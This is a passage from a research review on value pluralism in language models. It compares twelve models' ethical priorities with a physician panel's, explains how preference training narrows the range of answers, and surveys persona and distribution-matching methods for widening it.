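The four weights are the ones that best fit a decision-maker's answers to all 50 cases. They can be calculated from the published results, except for a constant added to all four, which cancels out here because the four entries of this vector add up to zero. With the weight on justice set to zero, the physicians' pooled votes give weights of 0.320 for autonomy, 0.209 for beneficence and 0.036 for nonmaleficence. The sum is −0.640 + 0.209 + 0.072, or −0.359, which corresponds to 41% of physicians choosing the hold. GPT-5.2's weights, in the same order, are −0.221, 0.409 and −0.042, giving a sum of 0.767, which corresponds to 68%.

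That 68% also shows a limit of the method, which is that four fixed weights can describe a model's overall leaning across many cases but predict individual answers poorly. GPT-5.2 gave near-identical answers on 80% of the cases, so its actual share on any one case is usually close to 0 or 100%.

To make decision-makers easier to compare, the researchers convert the weights into a value profile whose four shares add up to 100%:

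share of *v* = exp(*w*ᵥ / 0.262) / Σ exp(*w*ᵤ / 0.262), summed over the four principles *u*

They chose the constant 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. Dividing by such a small number enlarges the differences. Autonomy has a share of 43.7% in the physicians' pooled profile and 6.1% in GPT-5.2's, but their predicted choices differ much less, though still substantially. If one option promotes autonomy, the other promotes beneficence, and nothing else is at stake, the underlying weights predict that 53% of physicians would choose autonomy and that GPT-5.2 would do so 35% of the time.

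### How close are the models to the physicians?

The table gives the profiles as percentages, with the models in order of their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the pooled physicians.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 0.016 |
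| Mistral Large | 22.1 | 32.7 | 21.1 | 24.1 | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 44.5 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.9 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 25.6 | 0.094 |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17.3 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 0.095 |
| GLM 4.6 | 11.1 | 51.9 | 15.2 | 21.8 | 0.108 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19.1 | 66.5 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 0.109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 | 0.128 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9 | 58.5 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 0.149 |
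| Sonar Pro | 12.8 | 16.1 | 32.0 | 39.1 | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1 | 43.1 | 8.5 | 40.3 | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 | 0.176 |

Chandak and colleagues used the differences among physicians to judge whether a model's divergence from them was unusual. They measured how far each physician's profile was from one fitted to the others, repeated this over 10,000 resamplings of the panel, and found that 95% of the divergences were below 0.147. Eight models were also below this threshold. The other four, Kimi K2, Sonar Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, give autonomy much less weight than the physicians do.

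This result is fairly reassuring about most of the models, but divergence doesn't show which values a model weights more or less than physicians do. All twelve models give autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians do. Six give it less than any individual physician on the panel, the lowest of whom gave it 16.7%. Two of those six, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM 4.6, still count as within range because the rest of their profiles are closer to the physicians'. Autonomy was the top value for 12 of the 25 physicians and for none of the models.

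The individual rows are sensitive to how the cases were labelled. When eight physicians labelled the cases afresh, a majority chose a different label for only 38 of the 400 combinations of option and principle. Yet after the profiles were refitted with these changes, 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value and only 2 kept the same full ranking of the four values. The order of the models by divergence from the physicians changed less (a rank correlation of 0.79), with Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large still the closest and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro still the furthest. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that GPT-5.2 is further from these physicians than Gemini 3 Pro is, but much less safe to conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 puts the avoidance of harm first.

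The physicians' range is also uncertain, because each physician's profile is based on 50 answers, compared with about 500 for each model. The extra noise widens the range, making it easier for a model to fall within it. In an alternative analysis that pulls noisy individual profiles towards the group average, eight models each had a probability above 85% of lying outside the range.

The panel was also a convenience sample. Its members came mainly through academic medical centres and volunteered about an hour each. The researchers do not list psychiatry among the panel's specialties. Between the two versions of the study, the panel lost three physicians and gained eight, and Kimi K2 moved from inside the range to just outside it. Physicians in another country or in community practice might put less weight on autonomy, and the models would then look closer to them.

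Model updates can also change the answers. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, on the same cases in July 2026. It was more consistent than GPT-5.2, with near-perfect agreement on 92% of the cases. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on 6 of the 50 cases, and its share for autonomy was 12%, roughly double GPT-5.2's. Its divergence of 0.141 was just within the physicians' range.

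### Do the models disagree with one another?

On ValuePrism, the models differed from one another in their priorities about as much as the physicians did, so switching to another model could make a difference. The average divergence was 0.100 between pairs of models and 0.114 between pairs of physicians. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.064 to 0.040, so either group could be the more varied.

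The models' advice varied less than their priorities. Pairs of models agreed on 60% to 92% of the cases, and pairs of physicians on 38% to 82%. Models with different priorities can still recommend the same thing, since the patient's welfare and avoiding harm can both be reasons for a hold. Noise probably also explains some of the gap between models and physicians, because the comparison used each model's majority answer over ten tries but only one answer from each physician.

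Older models showed a similar pattern. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 write 1,248 multiple-choice questions on medical ethics and answer them all. Twelve physicians each answered about a tenth of the questions. The models agreed with one another on 76.8% of answers, while the physicians agreed with one another on 55.9%. Physicians and models agreed on 57.9%, so a physician was about as likely to agree with a model as with another physician.

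Soffer and colleagues suggested that the models might be useful as ethics consultants because they agreed with each other more than the physicians did, but acknowledged that the physicians' disagreement could reflect value pluralism. The first suggestion is weak because models can agree without being right, as they did on the autonomy cases. The physicians also came from different countries, so differences in law and custom may explain part of their disagreement.

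A more recent comparison includes no physicians but covers a wider range of topics, including research ethics and public health. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, put 60 short yes-or-no cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B, three times each. Depending on the model, all three answers matched on 85% to 100% of the cases. This is weaker evidence of consistency than ValuePrism provides, because the study used fewer repeats and a temperature of 0, which suppresses most random variation.

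The kappa across models was 0.55, and at least one model dissented on 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, which endorsed the proposed action only 17% of the time, compared with 39% to 44% for the others. Without it, the number of cases with any disagreement falls to 14. The 0.55 is not directly comparable with the ValuePrism physicians' 0.244, because the cases are different and Mitsuyama and colleagues rated 17 of theirs as easy. They also compared the models' reasons in seven cases where every model had answered no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially.

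*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with ValuePrism, makes the strongest claim of uniformity. The study gave 208 cases to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each case put two values in conflict, such as a patient's wish to try a risky gene therapy and the duty to avoid harm. When justice was one of the two, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, and all 11 chose it at a higher rate than any other value. Among kinds of justice, they most favoured equal distribution of resources, ahead of priority for the sickest patients.

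This is hard to reconcile with ValuePrism, where justice had the largest share for only 3 of the 12 models and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 5%. The two studies used different models, but their different cases probably explain more of the discrepancy. In the rare-disease set, the models' choices depended strongly on who made the decision. The odds that OpenAI's GPT models would choose autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did.

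Zhao and colleagues interpret this as deference to authority. But they did not vary the decision-maker while holding the rest of the case fixed, and a dilemma that goes to a committee probably differs in other ways from one a patient faces alone. Nearly all the justice dilemmas involved committees, so the data cannot separate a preference for justice from a response to the committee. They also took only one answer per case from each model and had no human answers for comparison. The safest conclusion is that a value profile describes a model's answers to a particular set of cases and may change with another set.

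### One model in place of many physicians

Suppose 1,000 patients face a dilemma on which the panel voted 18 to 7. If each patient saw a randomly chosen member of the panel, about 720 would get one recommendation and 280 the other. A patient who then saw a second member would hear a different recommendation 42% of the time. If all 1,000 consulted the same model instead, nearly all of them would probably get the same recommendation, and asking again would rarely change it. If that were the minority's recommendation, nearly all the patients would get advice that only 7 of the 25 panel members supported.

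Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture. Variety among models does little to prevent it, because a patient usually consults only one, such as the assistant on their phone or the system their hospital has bought. An opinionated doctor may also give every patient much the same advice, but sees a limited number of patients and may have colleagues who disagree.

It is still unknown how much this would narrow the advice patients receive, because none of these studies followed real patients or clinicians. The ValuePrism cases also state what the patient or family wants and end with one recommendation, whereas in a real conversation a patient could object and the model might change its advice. Whether such variation in advice is worth keeping is a separate question.

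Consulting several models would restore some variety, since pairs of models disagreed on 8% to 40% of the ValuePrism cases. Someone would still have to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers, and both choices would favour some values over others. Adding models would not correct a tendency they all share, and by the original labels all twelve gave autonomy less weight than the physicians did.

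## Why do models narrow the range of views, and can training widen it?

The near-unanimous recommendations in the physician study probably come from how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Chandak and colleagues tested finished commercial models, so their data cannot show which stage of training removed the variety. Other researchers compared open models stage by stage, or tried to widen the range again with further training, but they used summaries, survey questions and everyday moral situations rather than dilemmas that physicians had judged.

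### From many voices to one answer

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and sampling from those probabilities. During pretraining, it learns to predict text by a huge number of writers who disagree, and it predicts best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that base models, which have had only this training, partly match the spread of opinions in that text. A base model's split may still differ from psychiatrists', because the text is not a sample of their opinions. But suppose a base model happens to recommend the hold in the psychiatric case 72% of the time and discharge 28%, the same proportions as an 18–7 vote.

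Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers collect example replies and adjust the model to make those replies more probable. The model therefore picks up the spread of recommendations in the examples. It would keep its 72–28 split if it saw enough examples that divide the same way, but if every example recommends the hold, it moves towards recommending the hold 100% of the time.

In preference training, raters compare pairs of replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more replies like the ones the raters chose. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the ideal end point of this process as

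π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

Here π_ref is the model before preference training, *r* is the reward that the raters' choices imply, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the reply that recommends the hold. The usual method of turning choices into rewards gives the hold an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With β at 0.1, the odds of a hold rise by a factor of exp(4.05), about 58. The model's probability of recommending the hold therefore rises from 72% to 99.3%, even though only 60% of raters preferred it.

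Without the penalty, the ideal model would never recommend discharge. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to the goal of maximising average reward. If the hold earns 0.51 and discharge 0.50, a model that chooses the hold with probability *p* earns 0.50 + 0.01*p* on average, which is highest when *p* is 1. The penalty counteracts this incentive but does not remove it.

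Sampling can narrow the answers further. A temperature below 1 favours the most probable answers, so at 0.6 a 72–28 split becomes about 83–17. This cannot explain the physician study, which used a temperature of 1.0. Raising the temperature also works poorly as a fix. Bringing 99.3% back to 73% would take a temperature of about 5, which would garble nearly every other word in a written reply.

### What happens at each stage of a real model

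The arithmetic describes an ideal optimum, and real training stops short of it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It studies Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The researchers drew 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

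| Version of Olmo 3 | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (skips the first two stages) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity during instruction tuning, on about 2.3 million examples that came from two other models. Instruct used a broader mix of sources and lost less at that stage and more in preference training. This fits the idea that a model's outputs reflect the diversity of its training examples, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because the developers built Instruct on top of the already narrowed Think model. Switching off Think's written reasoning did not restore its diversity, so the written reasoning did not cause the narrowing. RL-Zero kept nearly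 all its diversity but solved only 50–61% of grade-school maths problems, compared with Think's 93%.

Other models narrow at other stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an earlier study in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and preference training removed it. After preference training, for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, all replies to the same question had the same meaning. Some of this agreement is desirable, since the questions have true answers. However, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the majority answer from 16 replies on this test made every model less accurate, because the models tended to settle on the misconception.

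Narrowing is also not universal. Skobelev and colleagues measured the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's probability by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. For example, two physicians drawn from a panel split 18–7 agree 58% of the time, so a model that always gives the same answer would have a ratio of 1.7. On three large opinion surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth was much closer to 1. On programming tasks, two of the four gave more varied answers than human programmers.

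The reason preference training narrows opinions in particular is less certain. One proposed cause is typicality bias. According to research that Skobelev and colleagues summarise, raters tend to favour replies to which a base model already assigns a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If so, preference training would make a 72–28 split more lopsided even when the raters had no view on the ethics. This is plausible for commercial assistants, but outsiders cannot check it because developers do not release a copy of the model from each training stage. Developers may also want an assistant to give consistent advice, in which case part of the narrowing is intentional.

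### Does one response now contain what many used to?

A model that gives similar replies each time may still present several views, if each reply contains them all. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argued that this is largely what happens. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, sampling five replies per question from the base model. The chat model's replies were more alike, but on the contested questions they were also about eleven times as long. Most base replies took one side, while the chat model presented both sides much more often.

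Lake and colleagues also checked whether useful material had gone missing. GPT-4 rated how much of each base reply a chat reply covered, and how helpful the base reply was. When the chat reply left a lot out, the omitted material was usually unhelpful. The researchers concluded that most of the apparent loss came from quality control and from combining information in one reply. Distributional pluralism had fallen, but Overton pluralism had risen.

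The evidence has two weaknesses. GPT-4 is a tuned assistant and may undervalue content that assistants tend to omit. The contested questions also ranged from whether the gender pay gap is a myth to whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and balance has little merit in a reply to the second.

Karouzos and colleagues later tested the quality-control explanation on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured how much of the lost diversity was still missing when they counted only correct replies. The share still missing was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% in maths, and 38% and under 10% on two programming tests. Quality control therefore explains nearly all the narrowing on some tasks and little on others. The method does not work for ethical dilemmas because it requires an answer key to separate errors from legitimate minority answers. On PRISM, a collection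 of conversations about values and contested topics, Think lost 78% of its diversity, but the measure cannot show which views disappeared. It would also score two replies that each set out both sides as nearly identical.

The claim about gathering views fits the physician study fairly well, because the models discussed most of the relevant principles before recommending one option.

### OvertonScore: do people find their view in the response?

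A model can mention a view in terms that the people who hold it would not recognise. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 1,208 participants, recruited to represent the US population, to rate how well models' responses represented their own viewpoints. Eight models each answered 60 questions on social and political topics. The study collected 28,992 ratings, or 24 per person and about 60 per response.

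The researchers group the participants on each question into clusters with similar opinions. A response covers a cluster if the cluster's rating reaches a threshold of 4. For a question with *K* clusters, where *r*ₖ is the rating from cluster *k*, the score is

coverage = (number of clusters with *r*ₖ ≥ 4) / *K*

A model's OvertonScore is the share of opinion clusters whose members feel represented by its response, averaged over the questions. If opinion on a question fell into five clusters and a response satisfied people in two of them, the score for that question would be 0.4. The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 the highest, so a typical response left people in well over half the clusters feeling poorly represented. This counts against a strong reading of Lake and colleagues' claim. Tuned models may include more views in a response than base models do, but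 many people still do not find their own view among them.

The score gives small and large clusters equal weight. This suits a test of whether a view is present at all, but it still requires deciding how wide the window should be. The score also depends on people's reactions, so someone may rate a fair summary of their position poorly because the response goes on to criticise it.

New human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the researchers also built an automated judge. It ranked the models much as the human raters did (a rank correlation of 0.88), so it is useful for comparing models, but it may still be wrong about any particular response. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* instead breaks people's replies in real discussions into separate claims and counts how many of them a model's response covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed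 their own belief, so a patient who tells a model that they want to go home might see fewer of the arguments for staying.

### Combining several community models

An early remedy left the main model unchanged and gave it other models to draw on. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) trained six copies of a small open model, Mistral-7B, one for each combination of political leaning (left-wing, centrist or right-wing) and source (news or social media). Each copy was trained only to predict its own community's text, with no direct reward for pluralism.

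When a user asks a question, all six community models write a comment. For Overton pluralism, the main model summarises the comments into one response. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and answers from that. For distributional pluralism, it works out a separate set of answer probabilities *d*ᵢ after reading each comment and averages them:

*d* = Σ *w*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

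Each weight *w*ᵢ is a community's share of the population. If three equally large communities led the main model to hold the psychiatric patient with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the combined probability would be 0.6.

Feng and colleagues tested the summaries on a dataset that lists the values at stake in everyday situations, and used another model to check how many of those values each response reflected. When chat models wrote the summaries, coverage was 28% higher than the best alternative for Llama 2 13B and 50% higher for ChatGPT. On moral dilemmas, the averaged probabilities were about 16% closer to the target than the best alternative's. But for ambiguous dilemmas, the researchers assumed the target was a 50–50 split, so the result shows only that the system became less certain where it was meant to.

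The gains did not carry over to health. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the same system on 1,649 health situations, such as refusing a vaccine. All eight chat models covered more values when told to reflect diverse values than when they used comments from the six community models. With ChatGPT, coverage was 32% with the instruction, 27% with no special method and 18% with the community models. The system did relatively better at matching answer distributions. Coverage was probably poor because political news and posts contain little about topics such as the ethics of donating a kidney, so the community models' comments gave the main model little to summarise.

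*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) replaces the community models with personas written by another language model. This makes the comments more relevant to health but removes the only part of the method that came from real communities.

### Rewarding a model for covering distinct views

Reinforcement learning can instead train a single model to set out several views unprompted. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, first released in February 2026) starts from ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 social situations with perspectives that a language model generated and people then reviewed. ValuePrism has no connection with the physician study, but it is the source of the values in the original test of the community models. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and made sure that each situation had at least five perspectives.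 They then trained small models on 16,000 example replies before applying reinforcement learning on 12,000 situations.

In the reinforcement stage, the model writes several responses to the same situation, each consisting of a list of perspectives and a summary. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format (at most 0.2)

Coverage is the share of the dataset's perspectives that the response matches, as judged by a program that compares meanings. Each generated perspective can match only one reference, so a vague sentence cannot earn credit several times. Uniqueness is the share of the listed perspectives that remain after duplicates are merged. A response that matches three of six references and lists five perspectives, two of them the same, has a coverage of 0.5 and a uniqueness of 0.8. If the researchers awarded points continuously instead of in steps,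 it would earn 0.99 plus the format bonus. Training then raises the probability of responses that score above their group's average. In a run without the uniqueness term, the responses kept getting longer and more repetitive.

After training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored an average of 47.2 on held-out situations from the same dataset. Before training, it scored 21.0, or 27.3 when explicitly asked for several perspectives. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 when asked for several perspectives.

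The gains were smaller on an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, which used an automated judge. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, against 0.337 for the untrained model with an explicit request, a relative gain of 27% compared with 73% on the original dataset. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the gain fell from 72% to 10%. GPT-5.4 scored higher than both, at 0.441, and the community-model system scored 0.389. The training therefore carries over to new questions, but the models probably also learned the style of one machine-written dataset. The training also teaches models to describe more views, but this may not change which view they would recommend.

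### Training on the shares of human answers

If narrow examples produce narrow models, divided examples should produce divided ones. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested this on 1,506 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The study, published in October 2026, used 70% of the questions to train Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and kept the rest for choosing settings and testing. For each question *x* and answer *v*, training minimises

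L = −Σₓ Σᵥ P(*v* | *x*) log Q(*v* | *x*)

where P is the share of people who gave the answer and Q is the model's probability. The loss is lowest when the two are equal.

The average Earth Mover's Distance between the model and the public fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had never seen, nearly as low as the 0.12 on its training questions. Choosing the best temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17, because temperature can even out the probabilities of a model's answers but cannot change their order. Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on the others. For almost every pair of training and test topics, the model moved closer to the public, with the largest gains between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions.

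As a side effect, the training made the model less accurate on most topics in a general-knowledge test. In a separate experiment, Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*. The model then cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. Because the experiments used a single model of this size, it is hard to know whether a larger one would have the same problems.

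Skobelev and colleagues' experiments with four models and three surveys support the main result, although they trained the models on individual people's answers rather than on the share of people who gave each answer. After about 3,000 answers, the chance that two of a model's answers matched was typically within 10% of the human figure for every combination of model and survey. The improvement held for respondents whose answers were not used in training. Training on fewer answers could make a model's answers less varied, as when the model that began close to the human level became more than twice as repetitive as people on one survey before it recovered. Like entropy, this measure doesn't show which answer is most common, so Jo's distances are better evidence that a model can learn the opinions themselves.

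None of these studies used a panel of experts as the human reference for ethical dilemmas. VITAL is the closest in subject, but it draws on public surveys and existing value datasets rather than clinicians' votes. The eligible work on Overton pluralism in Wu and Bodhwani's review, which covers literature up to October 2026, dealt only with whole populations, not subgroups.

Training on vote shares looks the easiest to adapt because a panel's votes are already in the right form. But the existing panels are small. The 25 physicians gave 1,250 answers to 50 dilemmas, whereas Jo trained on about 1,050 questions, and Skobelev and colleagues needed around 3,000 answers for reliable results. Testing the model would also require keeping some of the 50 dilemmas out of training. A model trained on the rest might learn those particular votes without learning how physicians divide on a new case.

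## Does a demographic persona change a model's moral decisions?

A persona can be added to a prompt in one sentence, whereas training a model on a panel's votes takes thousands of answers. It helps to know how much that sentence changes the model's answers, and whether rewording the prompt would change them as much, before asking whether it makes the model resemble the people it describes. Most of the evidence comes from moral dilemmas that researchers also put to the general public. The main clinical study tests professional roles, such as emergency physician, rather than demographics.

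### Political personas in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online experiment about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a woman and two elderly people. The dilemmas vary nine features, including how many characters are at risk, their age and social status, and whether they are crossing legally.

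Kim and colleagues put 10,000 such scenarios to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, in a study published in April 2025. All three models are now several generations old. The researchers wrote 14 personas in seven contrasting pairs, one pair each for age, gender, culture, religion, politics, income and education. Their Moral Decision Distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of average marginal component effects, with one effect for each of the nine features:

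MDD(A, B) = √ Σₖ [AMCEₖ(A) − AMCEₖ(B)]², for k = 1 to 9

The political personas changed GPT-4o's decisions the most, with a distance of 0.48. A distance of that size could come from a change of 16 percentage points in each of the nine effects or a change of 48 points in just one.

The distance does not distinguish a weaker preference from a reversed one. A drop in the status effect from +0.30 to +0.10 adds as much to the distance as a drop from +0.10 to −0.10, but only the second changes which characters the model tends to save. GPT-4o reversed its preference on social status under a political persona, while none of the human subgroups in the comparison reversed a preference on any feature.

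Part of the distance may reflect how strong the models' preferences are in general. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes larger models as having preferences close to the human average in the Moral Machine, but choosing almost deterministically where people's choices are more graded. If a model tripled every human effect, the distance between any two groups would triple too. But tripling a small positive effect cannot make it negative, so the overall strength of the models' preferences cannot explain the reversal.

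It is unclear whether current models would behave the same way. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same nine-effect method to newer models, including reasoning models, but it measures their distance from the average human participant rather than how much a political persona would change their decisions.

Persona effects measured in older models may not carry over to newer ones. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 57 persona attributes in seven pairs of small open models, each pair consisting of a base model and a further-trained version. They define a persona effect as the change in the log-odds of an answer when one attribute changes, so an effect of 1 would turn an even split into 73–27. They then tested whether the changes that training made to these effects in one pair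 could predict the changes in another. In 40 of 42 tests, the first pair's pattern of changes, adjusted only for overall strength, gave worse predictions than multiplying all of the second pair's base effects by a single number.

Training can also strengthen the effects of some attributes while weakening those of others. In OLMo-3, instruction tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. These are small models and few of the questions resemble the Moral Machine, but the result makes GPT-4o's behavior a poor basis for predicting how its successors will behave.

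### Personas that argue with one another

The Moral Machine varies one characteristic at a time, but real people have many at once. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave each persona an age, a gender, a country, a social class, a political ideology and a personality trait. They sampled 500 of roughly 10,000 possible combinations and tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B on 131 disputes between friends, partners and relatives. They took the disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing ones on which human raters had disagreed strongly.

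Each persona rated the blame from 1 (the author is clearly at fault) to 5 (the others are). The human ratings averaged 3 on every dispute. For every model except Qwen3, the average was below 3 in every persona group, so the personas changed how much these models blamed the author but not whom they blamed more. Politics and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most, while open and agreeable personas were more lenient than conscientious ones. Age and gender had weaker effects, and social class had no significant effect. With up to 65,500 ratings per model, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so how the characteristics rank is more informative than which ones are significant.

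Adding a persona also had an effect of its own. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona and lower with every group of personas, so even the relatively lenient personas made it harsher on the author. Llama 4 and Qwen3 generally became more lenient when given a persona. Someone who compares only a conservative persona with the unconditioned model, for example, may therefore attribute to conservatism a shift that any persona would have caused.

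Changing the point of view had a larger effect than changing the group. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to imagine being the author, its average rose from 2.72 to 3.30, and when they told it to imagine being the opponent, it fell to 1.82. No persona group moved GPT-4o's average past the midpoint. Reversing the order of the two sides also raised Llama 4's average from 2.71 to 3.05, which removed its tendency to blame the author.

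The researchers then paired personas that had disagreed and let them argue for up to five rounds, with a new rating after each turn. A debate ended early if the ratings converged. Libertarian personas reached consensus most often, while authoritarian ones argued for longer and agreed less. Personas high in openness or agreeableness also reached consensus more often, but when a debate ended in consensus, personas low in these traits were more likely to end with their original answer. A high consensus rate can therefore mean that a persona persuades others or that it gives in easily.

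The personas' rhetoric also differed, at least as scored by a language model. Libertarian-left personas made more emotional appeals and authoritarian ones appealed more to authority, although every political group relied mostly on logical argument. The models also became more confident in their ratings over a debate whether or not they had changed their minds, so their confidence at the end is a poor sign that the argument resolved anything.

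### How much of the shift is noise or wording?

A persona adds words to a prompt, and any change to a prompt may change a model's answers. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) controlled for this by comparing 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant". Answers varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases on all seven models tested, most of which are now obsolete.

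Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separated persona effects from random variation in 15 more recent models. Each model played 100 characters and answered the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people to rate considerations such as harm, fairness and loyalty from 0 to 5. The researchers asked every question ten times. Where μ is a persona's average rating on a question and σ is the standard deviation of its repeated ratings, they define

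susceptibility = average over questions of [standard deviation of μ across personas]

robustness = 1 / [average of σ over personas and questions]

Their "robustness" measures how repeatable a model's ratings are when the wording stays the same. It ranged from about 3.3 for Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3, whose repeated ratings typically varied by 0.30 points, to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratings varied by 0.01. Susceptibility, which measures how much ratings change across personas, ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 points, so even extremely repeatable models changed their moral ratings substantially when the persona changed. In every model, switching personas changed the ratings at least twice as much as repeating the question did.

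Costa and colleagues infer that susceptibility comes mainly from pretraining, because it differs little between developers. They may be right, but the developer still accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, and 15 models are too few to tell whether this was chance. The characters also had written descriptions, which may have given the models more usable information than an age and a gender would.

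Sparse demographic details can have almost no effect on a model's moral judgments. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models judge a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The personas differed in age, gender and whether they were students. An age difference of 15.7 years shifted the ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. Student status had a similarly small effect.

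This is compatible with the large political effects elsewhere. Calling a persona "conservative" nearly specifies its view of authority or status, whereas "aged 45" implies very little about its view of billing fraud. The dilemma also matters. Most people think better of a physician who reports fraud than of one who stays silent, so a persona may be less able to change the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' verdicts on everyday disputes are least stable in borderline cases, and that changing the point of view or the structure of the prompt shifts blame without any new evidence. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose disputes that divided people, which probably made their models' verdicts easier to change.

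The phrasing of the persona matters too. Zhou and colleagues found that, in all six pairs of models they tested, persona patterns fitted to one set of prompts predicted answers to a reworded prompt less well than patterns refitted to the new wording. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often worsened predictions only slightly. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, in which the characteristics belong to the user asking for advice rather than to a character the model plays. They conveyed the same age, gender or ethnicity in six ways, including a name, an explicit statement and a past conversation. Explicit statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues did. If role-play works similarly, experiments that state a persona's demographics explicitly may exaggerate how much those characteristics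 matter when a model has to infer them.

### An emergency physician on request

Developers of medical software often tell a model that it is a doctor, hoping for better answers. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, tested this on five open medical models: four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 and Google's MedGemma-27B. A one-sentence instruction made the model an emergency physician, a bold or cautious version of that physician, an emergency nurse, or a "helpful assistant". Another condition had no persona.

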